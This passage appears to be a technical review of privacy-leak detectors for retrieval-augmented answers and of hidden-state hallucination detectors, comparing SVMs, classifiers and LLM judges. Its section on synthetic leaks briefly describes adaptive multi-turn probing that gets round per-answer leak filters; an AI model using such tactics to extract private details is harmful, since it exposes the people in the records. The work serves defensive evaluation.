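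The augmented SVM's borderline AUROC is at least 0.93, but its FPR95 is still between 21.8% and 41.0%. If 1% of medical answers leak private details and the threshold catches 95% of those leaks, about 28% of flagged answers are real leaks when all the safe answers resemble the public ones, but only 4% are when they all resemble the lookalikes. Real traffic probably falls between these cases, and a system that answers questions about patient files may be closer to the second.

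### How the stress test works

The ordinary and borderline tests use the same leaks, so any fall in AUROC between them must come from the change in safe answers. Suppose every leak is written as a case discussion and every safe answer in the ordinary test as public information. A score that measures only style would then separate the two groups perfectly. In the borderline test, the safe answers are also written as case discussions, so that score's AUROC drops to 0.5, while the AUROC of a score that measures only the leak doesn't change.

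Most scores will respond to both, and a simple model gives a rough idea of the proportions. If the scores of safe and leaking answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the gap between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For the mixture in medicine, an AUROC of 0.995 corresponds to a gap of 3.6 and 0.725 to a gap of 0.8. The mixture therefore kept about 23% of its separation when the safe text changed. By the same calculation it kept 27% in finance and 51% in law, against 70%, 74% and 78% for the augmented SVM. Log-likelihoods often have long tails, so these percentages are only approximate.

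The method also applies to safety problems other than privacy and to models other than density models. A developer lists the features that correlate with the unsafe class in the training data but don't make an answer unsafe, writes safe examples with those features, and reruns the test using them as the safe class. Zafar and colleagues recommend this test for any classifier trained on synthetic examples of both classes.

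A fall in AUROC shows that the detector relied on something other than the unsafe content. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the developer may have missed the shortcut the detector uses.

### Did the mixture learn case style?

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the mixture had learned the professional voice used to discuss a client, patient or legal matter, and treated that voice as a sign of a leak. They call this the case-style confound. Their explanation is plausible, since their leaks describe individual cases and much of the public text gives general information.

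But only one of the five kinds of lookalike is a case report. Guideline quotations and population statistics, for example, are not about any particular person. If case style were the whole explanation, the mixture should flag case reports and pass most of the others. The rates below use the default threshold and include the answers on which the detector would have abstained.

| Kind of borderline-safe answer | Mixture, medicine | Mixture, finance | Mixture, law | Augmented SVM, medicine | Augmented SVM, finance | Augmented SVM, law |
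|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised case report | 97.5% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 13.1% | 26.9% | 3.4% |
| Population statistics | 89.5% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 5.0% | 47.7% | 18.0% |
| Guideline quotation | 87.0% | 58.3% | 72.8% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 0.5% |
| Second-person education | 88.4% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 2.0% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Empathetic deflection | 66.7% | 70.8% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |

In medicine and finance, the mixture flagged case reports at the highest rate. But it also flagged 87.0% of medical guideline quotations, and in law it flagged population statistics more often than case reports. Case style can account for some of the differences between rows, but not for the high rates in every row.

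A detector could do well on the ordinary test by recognising prose from a language model. Language models wrote all the leaks, while people presumably wrote most of the safe answers, which came from public forums, exams and reference works. Such a detector would fail on the borderline test, where a model wrote the safe answers too. This failure is more likely because Phi-3 wrote some of the leaks in the training data and all the safe answers in the borderline test.

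The lookalikes may also simply have been unfamiliar. In medicine, the mixture abstained on 31.6% of them because they fitted neither model. Others may have fallen between the safe mixture's clusters, where an answer can trigger a flag even if it looks little like a leak.

Under all three explanations, the mixture's score depended largely on something other than the private details. The data support that conclusion well but don't show what else the score depended on. One way to find out would be to have Phi-3 reword the public safe answers without changing their content. If the mixture flagged the reworded versions, case style could not be the reason.

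This matters for deployment because a language model writes every answer in a RAG system, including the harmless ones. The low false positive rates on the ordinary test come from public text written mostly by people, so those rates may not apply even to routine safe answers. The lookalikes are the only safe text in the study known to come from the same language models that wrote the leaks.

Another weakness is that the lookalikes may differ from the leaks in topic and length as well as in private details. Zafar and colleagues call the lookalikes counterfactual, but they had models write them from separate prompts instead of editing the leaks. A tighter test would change only the private details, for example by replacing the litigator with "a parent in a custody dispute" in the answer about her. Each safe answer would then be paired with a leaking version, much as Kadadekar's matched data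 paired safe and unsafe answers to the same question.

The mixture failed in all three fields, which makes the result more credible, but the tests are not independent. They share the same generators, encoders and prompt design, so a flaw in any of these would affect all three.

### Separating the method from the training data

The augmented SVM in the headline comparison differs from the baseline in both its type of model and its safe training data, which contain 4,000 extra answers. In an appendix, Zafar and colleagues report AUROCs for all four combinations of model and training data in medicine. These AUROCs cover every answer, including those on which the detector would abstain.

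| Model | Safe training data | Ordinary | Held-out generator | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Public answers | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.718 |
| Mixture | Public and borderline-safe | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.936 |
| One-class SVM | Public answers | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.898 |
| One-class SVM | Public and borderline-safe | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.958 |

Switching from the mixture to the SVM raises borderline AUROC by 0.18 when the training data stay the same. Adding borderline-safe answers to the mixture's training data raises it by 0.22. Doing both raises it by 0.24, so the SVM adds only 0.02 once the training data include borderline-safe answers. The two changes therefore seem to fix mostly the same problem, although the paper calls them mutually reinforcing.

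With about 9% more safe data, the same mixture reaches 0.936, so a team that already runs a mixture could get most of the improvement by adding suitable safe examples. This result also undermines the paper's suggestion that the collapse is inherent in detectors built from two one-class models.

The 0.18 may not come entirely from the SVM's scoring rule, because the mixture uses reduced embeddings and the SVM apparently doesn't. Testing the SVM on the reduced embeddings would separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the embeddings. The grid covers only medicine, so the balance in finance and law is unknown.

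The SVM's ν setting helps explain why the extra data are effective. In the law domain, it allows at most 1% of the safe training answers, or about 380 of 38,000 after augmentation, to fall outside the boundary. Even if all of these were borderline-safe answers, more than 90% of the 4,000 borderline-safe answers would still fall inside it. Training on them therefore almost guarantees that this SVM accepts similar text as safe, although the final decision also depends on the unsafe model's score.

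Phi-3 wrote the lookalikes in the test set, but they follow the same five subtypes and constraints as the Mistral lookalikes used in training. The augmented SVM could therefore do well by recognising those subtypes. The SVM trained only on public answers gives a better indication of how the method would handle a kind of safe answer that nobody thought to include. Its borderline AUROC in medicine was 0.898, compared with 0.958 after augmentation.

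Even 0.898 could be too high for other unfamiliar text, since it comes from one field and one set of lookalikes. A developer would get a better estimate by training on four of the five subtypes of borderline-safe answer, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each subtype has been left out once.

### Leaks from an unseen generator

The augmented SVM ranked Yi's leaks about as well as those of the three training models. AUROC rose slightly in medicine and finance and fell from 0.971 to 0.958 in law. This is good evidence that the detector had not just memorised the prose of the training models.

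The result on Yi's answers is weaker evidence that the detector recognises leaks. Yi's answers are also machine-written, and the test compares them with the same public safe text, so a detector that only recognised machine-written text would pass too. Yi's leaks may also have been easier to detect, because they all state the private details plainly, whereas about a quarter of the training models' leaks paraphrase the details, bury them or change the style.

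The law results show that a detector can rank answers well and still apply the wrong threshold. At the default setting, the augmented SVM caught 70–74% of legal leaks from each training model but only 51% of Yi's. Yi's leaks mostly scored above safe answers (AUROC 0.958), but many scored below zero, so the detector passed them.

A developer could lower the threshold, but would first need examples of the answering model's leaks to know that they score lower. Companies change the language model in a RAG system fairly often, and such a change could halve the catch rate without any obvious sign of trouble. Zafar and colleagues limit their claim to open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and do not extend it to the larger commercial models.

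### Is finance really harder?

At the default threshold, the augmented SVM flagged 36.0% of borderline-safe answers in finance, compared with 2.4% in medicine and 3.1% in law. The rate was highest for second-person education and population statistics, at almost half. Zafar and colleagues attribute the high rate in finance to numbers. Harmless financial advice is full of income bands, contribution limits and dollar amounts, which may look much like a single client's details.

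They also use law to show that the dominance of a single source isn't enough to cause the high false positive rate in finance. One forum dominates the safe data in both fields, but only finance has the high rate.

The comparison is flawed, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the finance detector is set to flag more. The default threshold catches 97.8% of leaks in finance but only 80.2% in medicine and 72.0% in law. At thresholds that catch 95% of leaks in every field, the borderline false positive rate is 21.8% in finance, 22.8% in medicine and 41.0% in law. At thresholds that catch 90%, the rates are 11.2%, 9.0% and 22.4%.

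The paper treats any gap that remains at equal catch rates as the real effect of financial numbers. At a 95% catch rate, there is no gap between finance and medicine, and at 90% the gap is about two points. Law is the difficult field on both measures. Numbers might still explain why some kinds of financial answer do worse than others, but the study doesn't give the rates for each kind at matched thresholds.

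A threshold of zero has no special meaning for a pair of SVMs, because each score includes an offset that depends on the model's own training data. Using zero can therefore give quite different catch rates in different fields. Developers should set the threshold separately for each field, as Zafar and colleagues advise.

Even so, they recommend the default for medicine and law, to limit false alarms for professionals. In medicine, if 1% of answers leak, about 89% of the detector's flags would be correct on ordinary traffic and about 25% on borderline traffic. However, the detector misses 20% of the medical leaks on which it makes a decision. In law it misses 28%, which is a lot for a filter meant as the last check before the user sees the answer.

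### What abstention leaves out

The main results cover only the answers on which the detector did not abstain, and someone still has to review the rest. On borderline-safe medical answers, the augmented SVM abstained on 107 of 1,000. At the threshold that catches 95% of leaks, it would also flag 22.8% of the remaining 893, or about 204. So roughly 311 of 1,000 harmless answers would be blocked or delayed. The same calculation gives about 245 for the augmented SVM in finance, 432 for it in law, and 847 for the mixture in medicine.

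Excluding abstentions does little to improve the augmented SVM's other figures. Including them lowers its borderline AUROC in medicine by less than 0.01. At the default threshold, including them changes the share of borderline-safe answers it flags from 2.4% to 4.0% in medicine, from 36.0% to 35.1% in finance and from 3.1% to 4.3% in law.

Abstention rates are useful in themselves because the team sets the cut-offs on ordinary data and does not change them afterwards. Both detectors abstained on less than 5% of ordinary safe answers in every field. The mixture's rate rose to 31.6% on medical lookalikes, so a developer could have seen that the text had changed without needing any labels. There was no such warning in law, where the mixture abstained on only 4.6% of the lookalikes and flagged 78.3% of the rest. Zafar and colleagues think the more varied legal sources gave the safe model a wider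 distribution, with fewer answers far out in its tail.

Sending an answer to a human reviewer also helps only if the reviewer can find the leak. In a human study for *QuasiLeak-Bench*, reviewers rarely spotted revealing groups of details unaided, and how much a detector helped them depended on its accuracy. The benchmark therefore requires detectors to return the revealing phrases and the attribute they disclose. The two-density score is a single number that doesn't show the reviewer which details caused it.

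### From synthetic leaks to real ones

Models wrote the leaks to a specification, without retrieving confidential records, and none came from a working RAG system. Zafar and colleagues did not measure whether the leaks were medically, financially or legally plausible. They call the ordinary AUROC for law mildly optimistic because they did not reserve a separate set of unsafe answers for that test. The borderline test in law uses the same leaks, so its result may be optimistic too.

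Some of the labels may also be wrong. A record is labeled unsafe if it contains a cluster of quasi-identifiers, and about 53% of the generated leaks contain only two. The litigator's description has five, more than any record in the training data. Two details such as an age and an occupation usually fit thousands of people. Some of the "leaks" may therefore identify nobody, and a detector that passed them would be marked wrong even though it was right in practice.

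*QuasiLeak-Bench* shows how much checking such data may need. It first selects details that are weak individually, then uses a language model to confirm that they reveal the attribute together, and only then generates the message. When a model instead wrote everything in one step, 55.5% of the messages passed the quality check, compared with 78% for the full procedure. The one-step messages failed mostly because a supposedly weak detail revealed the attribute by itself. The benchmark also inserts harmless distractors the same way as the revealing details, so that a detector can't succeed by noticing that something has been inserted.

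Human-written examples are hard to find. The same researchers searched 700 public documents, found 104 candidate groups that matched recorded facts about the author, and accepted 20 of them outright. That helps explain why Zafar and colleagues relied on synthetic leaks, but even a small hand-checked set from real case files would be worth adding to the tests.

Whether a description is a leak also depends on who receives it. A clinic arranging care may need to know that a guest has diabetes, while the accommodation provider does not. *QuasiLeak-Bench* gives detectors a policy that marks each attribute as keep, hide or neutral. The two-density detector has no such input, so it would score an answer about a patient the same whether it went to her doctor or a stranger.

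The detector is meant to stop people who probe for details about a particular person, but the experiments did not test it against an attacker who sees its decisions and adjusts the next question. Someone could ask for the litigator's age in one answer, her city in the next and her occupation in a third. The detector scores each answer separately, and no single answer would contain a cluster. Zafar and colleagues list leakage across several turns as future work, along with attacks tailored to the encoders or density models.

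Other defences have failed against this kind of persistence. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which a filter cut word-for-word copying of long passages to zero, but an attacker who adapted over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B. That filter looked for copied wording, so the figure doesn't predict how well a density detector would do. They also surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most tested only attacks that don't adapt, so the omission is common.

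Three of the study's eight researchers, Ganguly, Singh and Chaudhary, also co-wrote T3. The paper still challenges T3's premise that unsafe text looks unusual, and it reports a severe failure of its own baseline. But the same group designed the data, the stress test and the recommended detector, and no independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. *QuasiLeak-Bench*, the closest work in subject, found that existing privacy detectors transferred poorly to its messages, while a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its training set beat the strongest prompted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on messages built in the same way.

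## One-class scores against classifier probabilities and a model acting as judge

Zafar and colleagues also compared their augmented SVM with an ordinary classifier and with a language model asked to judge whether an answer identifies someone. They concluded that only the SVM is fit for deployment. However, they don't report the share of leaks that the other two detectors catch, so their figures are not enough to establish this.

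The classifier is a small neural network that takes the same embeddings as the SVM and outputs a probability that the answer is unsafe. The judge is Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its prompt defines quasi-identifiers and includes three safe and three unsafe examples from the field.

### What happens to 1,000 safe answers

All three detectors scored the same 1,000 borderline-safe answers in each field. All of these answers are safe, so a detector should pass every one. The published false positive rates exclude answers on which a detector abstained, so a detector that abstains a lot can look very accurate. Counts make the detectors easier to compare.

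| Field | Detector | Sent to review | Wrongly flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Augmented SVM | 107 | 21 | 872 |
| | Classifier | 850 | 4 | 146 |
| | Judge | 0 | 302 | 698 |
| Finance | Augmented SVM | 35 | 347 | 618 |
| | Classifier | 728 | 15 | 257 |
| | Judge | 0 | 86 | 914 |
| Law | Augmented SVM | 37 | 30 | 933 |
| | Classifier | 697 | 38 | 265 |
| | Judge | 0 | 54 | 946 |

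The classifier's false positive rate of 2.7% in medicine is 4 of the 150 answers it kept. A person would have to read the other 850. The SVM passes the most answers in medicine, but the judge passes far more than the SVM in finance and slightly more in law.

The judge does better than the SVM on both measures that Zafar and colleagues cite in the SVM's favour. It classifies all borderline answers, while the SVM classifies at least 89% of them. The judge's worst rate of wrongly flagged answers is 30.2%, compared with at most 36% for the SVM in its worst field. The case against the judge therefore rests on its speed, its cost and its lack of an adjustable threshold.

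### Why the classifier abstains so often

Training pushes the classifier's output towards 0 for safe answers and 1 for leaks, and most ordinary answers score close to 0 or 1. According to the paper, borderline-safe answers tend to fall in the uncertain band in between, and the abstention rule sends answers in that band to review.

The classifier may be uncertain because the evidence conflicts. These answers are safe, but Phi-3 wrote them, and the classifier, like the mixture, may have learned to treat Phi-3's phrasing as a sign of a leak. Testing on answers from a model that wasn't used to produce the training data would show whether this happened.

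If the classifier has to decide on every answer, it wrongly flags 28.3% of the borderline-safe answers in medicine, 47.1% in finance and 26.2% in law. In medicine, 279 of the 283 errors are on answers it would otherwise have sent to a person for review. Its error rate on the answers it would have sent to review in each field would be about 33% in medicine, 63% in finance and 32% in law. The abstention rule picks out the harder answers, but in medicine and law the classifier would have passed about two-thirds of them.

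The classifier's AUROC of 0.99–1.00 covers only the answers it keeps, which include just 15–30% of the borderline-safe ones. If the rule removed every answer with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, most of the remaining safe answers would score below 0.2 and most of the remaining leaks above 0.8, so the leak would score higher in nearly every pair of a leak and a safe answer. The AUROC would be close to 1 even if the classifier ranked the removed answers at random. The AUROC over all answers would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

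### Would another threshold help the classifier?

Zafar and colleagues' figures suggest that the classifier can decide on most borderline answers and still flag few of them, although they say no setting allows this. If the abstention rule removes a band around 0.5, the safe answers that the classifier still flags must score above that band. A developer could move the threshold to the top of the band and pass everything below it. The classifier would then flag 4 of the 1,000 answers in medicine, 15 in finance and 38 in law, and send none to review.

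However, any leak that scores inside the band would also pass. The paper reports neither the classifier's catch rate nor the share of leaks on which it abstains, so the number of missed leaks is unknown. It might be small, since most leaks probably score close to 1. But the leaks in the band could be the paraphrased ones, which a simpler filter is also least likely to catch.

Recalibrating the probabilities would not help much. Temperature scaling would only move the edges of the band, because it doesn't reorder the answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real abstention rules with an ideal one that keeps every correct decision before any wrong one. In medicine, the classifier is right about 717 of the 1,000 borderline-safe answers when it has to decide, so an ideal rule could keep all 717 without an error. The actual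 rule keeps 150 and gets four of them wrong. Closing this gap requires a score that reorders the answers, and in the paper's experiments only calibration methods that also used the input's features improved the order meaningfully.

The developer could also borrow the SVM's abstention rule, which would cut reviews in medicine from 850 to 107. Even if the classifier would have wrongly flagged all 107, it would still flag 176 of the other 893, or about 20%. The same calculation gives at least 45% in finance and 23% in law, so the developer would have to raise the threshold as well.

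### How many leaks does the judge catch?

The judge's low false positive rates in finance and law mean little without the share of unsafe answers it catches, because a judge that passed every answer would come first in the table above. The paper doesn't report that share in its main text or appendices, but the published AUROCs put some limits on it.

For a judge that only answers yes or no, with catch rate T and false positive rate F,

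AUROC = (1 + T − F) / 2.

In finance, the judge's AUROC is 0.94 and F is 8.6%, which gives a catch rate of about 97%. In law, the AUROC is 0.93 and F is 5.4%, which gives 91%. In medicine, the formula gives an impossible 114%, so the judge's output there must have more than two levels, with at least one stricter threshold that would flag fewer than 302 of the safe answers.

If the output has intermediate levels in the other fields too, these catch rates are upper limits. The same AUROCs would then be consistent with catch rates as low as 65% in finance and 39% in law, assuming that the ratio of leaks to safe answers never falls as the judge's score rises. In medicine, the catch rate would be at least 87%.

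The judge's ranges are wide enough to change the conclusion. To catch 90% of leaks, the SVM has to flag 11.2% of borderline-safe answers in finance and 22.4% in law. A judge near its upper limits would easily beat the SVM in both fields, but a judge near its lower limits would be unsafe to use alone. In medicine, the SVM has the better AUROC, at 0.965 against 0.92.

### Can a judge have an adjustable threshold?

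The paper calls the SVM and the classifier "calibratable", meaning that they have an adjustable threshold, but says the judge is not. It reports no calibration error for any of the three. By contrast, *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports calibration errors from 6.6% to 11.6% for a language model trained to give calibrated decisions, measured on two data sets that test whether claims are supported.

The judge's score has only a few levels because of how the researchers read its output. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) instead computes a continuous score from the probabilities of the verdict words, much as guard models do. A developer can set a threshold anywhere on that score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such continuous scores work better than discrete ones, which often produce ties. Qwen2.5-14B is an open model, so anyone running it can read these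 probabilities.

A judge model's verdict probabilities aren't always useful. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which tests checks on the stored memories of AI agents, found that scores from its Gemma and Llama models were nearly all close to yes or no, so there was no room to tune a threshold. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a different problem with judges that write out their reasoning first. Such a judge has already stated its conclusion by the time it reaches the verdict, so the probability of the verdict word only reflects that conclusion.

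At least one privacy judge has a tuned threshold. *AgentLeak* (2026) used 200 hand-labelled excerpts of AI agents' activity to set it at 0.72. The judge caught 92.6% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of safe excerpts.

A judge's error rates can still shift from one data set to another. *CTIGuardian* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to spot prompts that might draw out private details about cyber threats. The model missed 10.4% of these prompts and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones on one data set, but missed 4.3% and wrongly flagged 10.0% on another. The SVM's default threshold had a similar problem across fields, so with either method a developer would need labelled examples from each new setting.

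*RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) adjusts a moderation system to catch more harmful content. The system uses retrieval to help a language model moderate content, rather than to check the answers of a RAG system. Conventional versions caught 44% of harmful content, while the new version caught about 56%, with an overall accuracy of about 66%. The new version combines a decision rule that favours flagging with extra training examples and more varied retrieval, so the effect of the decision rule alone is unclear. A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly.

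A judge can also abstain when it is too uncertain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set the uncertainty above which the judge abstains, so that its error rate on the answers it does judge stays below a chosen level with high confidence. This guarantee is weak when leaks are rare, because if 1% of answers leak, a judge that passes every answer has an error rate of only 1%.

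### Cost and latency

Zafar and colleagues estimate that the SVM and the classifier each take about 5 milliseconds and cost $0.00001 per answer, while the judge takes about a second and costs $0.01. By these estimates, the judge costs about 1,000 times as much, although they write 10,000 in the text of the paper.

Other measurements also show that small models are much cheaper and faster. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of a million requests at $7–11 for small fine-tuned models and $463–2,702 for prompted models. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) measured typical delays of 718–917 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model, and under 20 milliseconds for two small classifiers.

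A one-second delay is too long for rechecking an answer every few words as the model writes it. One cent per answer would also be hard to justify for a free service that gives millions of answers a day. But a law firm with 1,000 answers a day would pay $10, probably less than it would pay lawyers to deal with a few false alarms. In finance, the SVM blocks or delays 382 of 1,000 borderline-safe answers, while the judge blocks 86. If each one takes an adviser a minute to deal with, using the judge saves almost five hours.

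The classifier matches the SVM on speed and cost, but as tested, it would need more human review than a busy service with many borderline answers could manage.

A slow judge can also check answers after users have seen them. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that uses a 744-billion-parameter judge in this way. When people checked 21 of its verdicts, they found about 76% sound. Such an audit can reveal a recurring fault but comes too late to stop a leak.

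Developers could also combine the methods by sending the judge only the answers that the SVM flags or abstains on. For 1,000 borderline-safe answers in finance, this would take 382 calls and cost $3.82. If the judge wrongly flagged 8.6% of those too, the system would block about 33 safe answers. The true number could be higher, because both detectors may misclassify the same answers. The judge could also pass some leaks that the SVM had caught. Zafar and colleagues suggest a second detector for abstentions but don't test one.

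### Other comparisons of judges and small detectors

The synthetic leaks may give the trained detectors an unfair advantage. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) studied unsupported claims, including those in RAG answers. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 99.6% when a model had written the faulty answers on request, but only 66–69% when the faults had occurred naturally. A simple prompted judge was competitive with trained detectors on the RAG data. If the same is true of privacy leaks, the performance of the SVM and the classifier would drop more than the judge's on real leaks, because they learned from leaks written on request, while the judge saw only a few examples in its prompt.

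Results for one judge may not apply to another. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three guard models label the same RAG answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for the three pairs of models was 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. On questions about financial crime, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of answers and WildGuard flagged 23.0%. A team that replaced Qwen2.5-14B with another judge would have to measure the new judge's error rates.

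Jeon and colleagues compared judges with small classifiers on ordinary chatbot replies, without retrieval. They trained the classifiers on labels from a vote of seven judges, then tested them on 42,899 replies from four newer models under attack. The larger classifier missed 14.6% of harmful replies, and 30% of its flags were correct. The judge with the best F1 score missed 20.8%, but 74% of its flags were correct. These figures are uncertain because, according to the paper, the test labels describe the prompts rather than the replies. The results imply that only about 5% of the replies counted as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with test sets made up mostly of hazardous prompts.

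Their training method could still suit a RAG system that produces too many answers for a judge to check them all. At one cent per answer, a judge could label 50,000 past answers for $500, and the developer could train a fast classifier on those labels. But the classifier would learn the judge's mistakes, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that label errors hurt detectors more when they are concentrated on particular kinds of answer than when they are random. People would need to check a sample of the labels, especially for borderline answers.

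## Experiments on answers the retrieved text does not support

Support depends on the retrieved passages, so a check for unsupported answers needs a new reference for each question. The prompt contains those passages and can serve as that reference. Several research groups have looked for signs of missing support in the answering model's hidden states. Some of their detectors are almost perfect on a single data set, but most fall close to chance on different data.

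### Distance from the prompt

In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) compare the hidden states of an answer with those of its prompt. These states come from attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 1,024 heads, and each produces one vector per token. For a 300-token prompt and a 20-token answer, each head gives a cloud of 300 vectors and a cloud of 20. The researchers expect the clouds to be further apart when the answer adds something that the retrieved passages don't contain.

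They measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For prompt vectors xᵢ and answer vectors yⱼ,

MMD² = mean k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 · mean k(xᵢ, yⱼ), with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₁ / σ).

The function k is a similarity between 0 and 1, and ‖x − y‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The first two means leave out each vector's similarity to itself. If both clouds come from the same distribution, the three means should be about equal and MMD² should be close to 0. The full score takes five steps:

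1. Run the prompt and answer through the model and record the vectors at up to six chosen heads.
2. Compute MMD² at each head, with σ set to the median distance between vectors.
3. Simulate 2,048 values of MMD² for the case where the two clouds have the same distribution, by giving the tokens random weights. Neighbouring tokens get related weights, because neighbouring words depend on each other.
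4. Compute p = (1 + number of simulated values at least as large as the real one) / 2,049.
5. Average 1 − p over the chosen heads. A higher average is more suspicious.

The distance needs no training, but choosing the heads normally requires labelled answers. The researchers rank every head by how much higher its mean score is for unsupported answers than for supported ones. They then add heads from the top of the list and keep the number that gives the best AUROC. In an earlier version of the paper, they also trained the similarity function k.

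The score is based on p instead of MMD² to make answers of different lengths comparable. However, p measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. A longer answer supplies more evidence, so at the same underlying distance it will tend to get a smaller p and a higher score. Comparing the score with answer length alone would show how much this matters.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which people marked the unsupported parts. SQuAD consists of short questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o labelled the answers used here.

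| Data set | Earlier version, fixed k | Earlier version, trained k | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.772 | 0.865 | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.641 | 0.664 | 0.60 |
| SQuAD | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.93 |

The method does much worse on RAGTruth, whose longer texts Oblovatny and colleagues consider closer to real use. In the paper's current version, its lead on Mistral is also smaller than the variation between runs. A simple score based on the model's uncertainty about its next token had AUROCs of 0.68 on the questions and 0.60 on the summaries, and another detector, HaloScope, had 0.92 on SQuAD. The paper gives conflicting figures for a fourth data set, the news summaries of XSum. One table repeats the SQuAD results under the XSum heading, while others give 0.55–0.60, which is probably right.

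### Nearer or farther?

The two versions of the paper report opposite effects. The earlier one found that unsupported answers lay nearer to the prompt than supported ones, and treated greater distance as a sign of a sound answer. It suggested that a model produces unsupported answers by superficially rephrasing the context instead of reasoning about it. In the current version, unsupported answers lie farther from the prompt because they bring in new information. Both explanations seem reasonable, and both versions reported AUROCs above 0.9 on SQuAD.

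The choice of heads may explain how both directions could work. The current procedure ranks heads by the score of unsupported answers minus the score of supported ones, so it picks heads where unsupported answers lie farther away. Reversing the subtraction would pick heads where they lie nearer. A model with 1,024 heads could easily contain some of each. The reported AUROCs come from held-out answers, so the chosen heads do help distinguish unsupported answers from supported ones on that data. But the direction may depend on which heads were chosen rather than hold for unsupported answers in general.

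The distances between answers and prompts correlated strongly with the scores of a separate model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Oblovatny and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the heads on inference data, so that developers would not have to label answers. They describe the results as competitive overall, but on SQuAD the AUROC fell to 0.40–0.43 because unsupported answers tended to be slightly closer to the prompt than supported ones. A developer without labelled answers could not detect this reversal.

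### Out-of-distribution scores without a reference set

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, start from out-of-distribution detectors for image classifiers. They treat the choice of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class, and adapt two scores that need no training. NCI measures how closely the model's last hidden state lines up with the weights of the top-ranked token. fDBD measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token overtook it. For a rival token c, the estimated distance is

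(logit of top token − logit of c) / ‖w_top − w_c‖,

where a logit is a token's raw score and w its weight vector. fDBD divides this by the hidden state's distance from the average training state, then averages over rival tokens and over all positions in the response. A low average suggests a wrong answer.

The main tests used common-sense questions (CSQA) and mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA), with no retrieved passages. Across two models, the scores had AUROCs of 0.66–0.72 on CSQA and 0.74–0.78 on the mathematics problems. The best version of fDBD beat the best of ten other methods by 1 to 4.5 points. Both scores reached 0.68 on TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions.

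A developer can't realistically average the hidden states of a model's entire training corpus. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace that average with the point at which the logits are as equal as possible, which for Llama-3.2-3B is zero. On CSQA, this worked better than a mean estimated from examples, with an NCI AUROC of 0.661 compared with 0.628. The resulting score no longer compares an answer with any reference data, so it counts as out-of-distribution detection mainly because it was derived from such a method.

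The score measures how decisively the model chose its words. Like the disagreement scores that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine by multiple testing, it reflects the model's uncertainty, not whether the passages support the answer. A confident answer that contradicts the passages could therefore get a good score. The researchers also acknowledge that the score's advantage can shrink on data sets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, as many RAG answers are.

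### Near-perfect results on one data set

The highest figures come from linear probes, linear classifiers trained on a hidden state. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained them on three open models with 7–8 billion parameters. Probes on each model's best layer had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four data sets. Methods that sample several answers and compare them scored 0.541 or lower. However, those methods did not use the answers being judged, because the data sets, rather than the models, supplied both the right and the wrong answers.

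Only one of the four, HaluEval-QA, puts relevant knowledge in the prompt as a RAG system would. The probes had AUROCs of 0.997–0.998 on it, but language models wrote its wrong answers, so the probes may detect them by their style or length. A much simpler measure, how widely the last token's attention is spread in the model's first layer, had an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. Aiersilan argues that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the knowledge supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and answer length could affect its attention too.

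The experimental design may also inflate the probes' scores. Each data set had about 400 items, with a right and a wrong answer to most questions. The split between training and test data kept the labels balanced but, unlike Kadadekar's, apparently didn't keep answers to the same question together, so a probe could train on one answer to a question and be tested on the other. The reported layer is the one with the highest AUROC, apparently on the test set itself, which had only about 80 items.

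Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same data set, and describes testing them on other data as an important next step. An earlier study had already done this with similar probes, and the results were poor.

### Close to chance on the next one

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested five detectors that use a model's internal states:

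- ReDeEP combines two measurements: how much the model attends to the supplied text, and how much its stored knowledge changes the next-token prediction.
- SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states.
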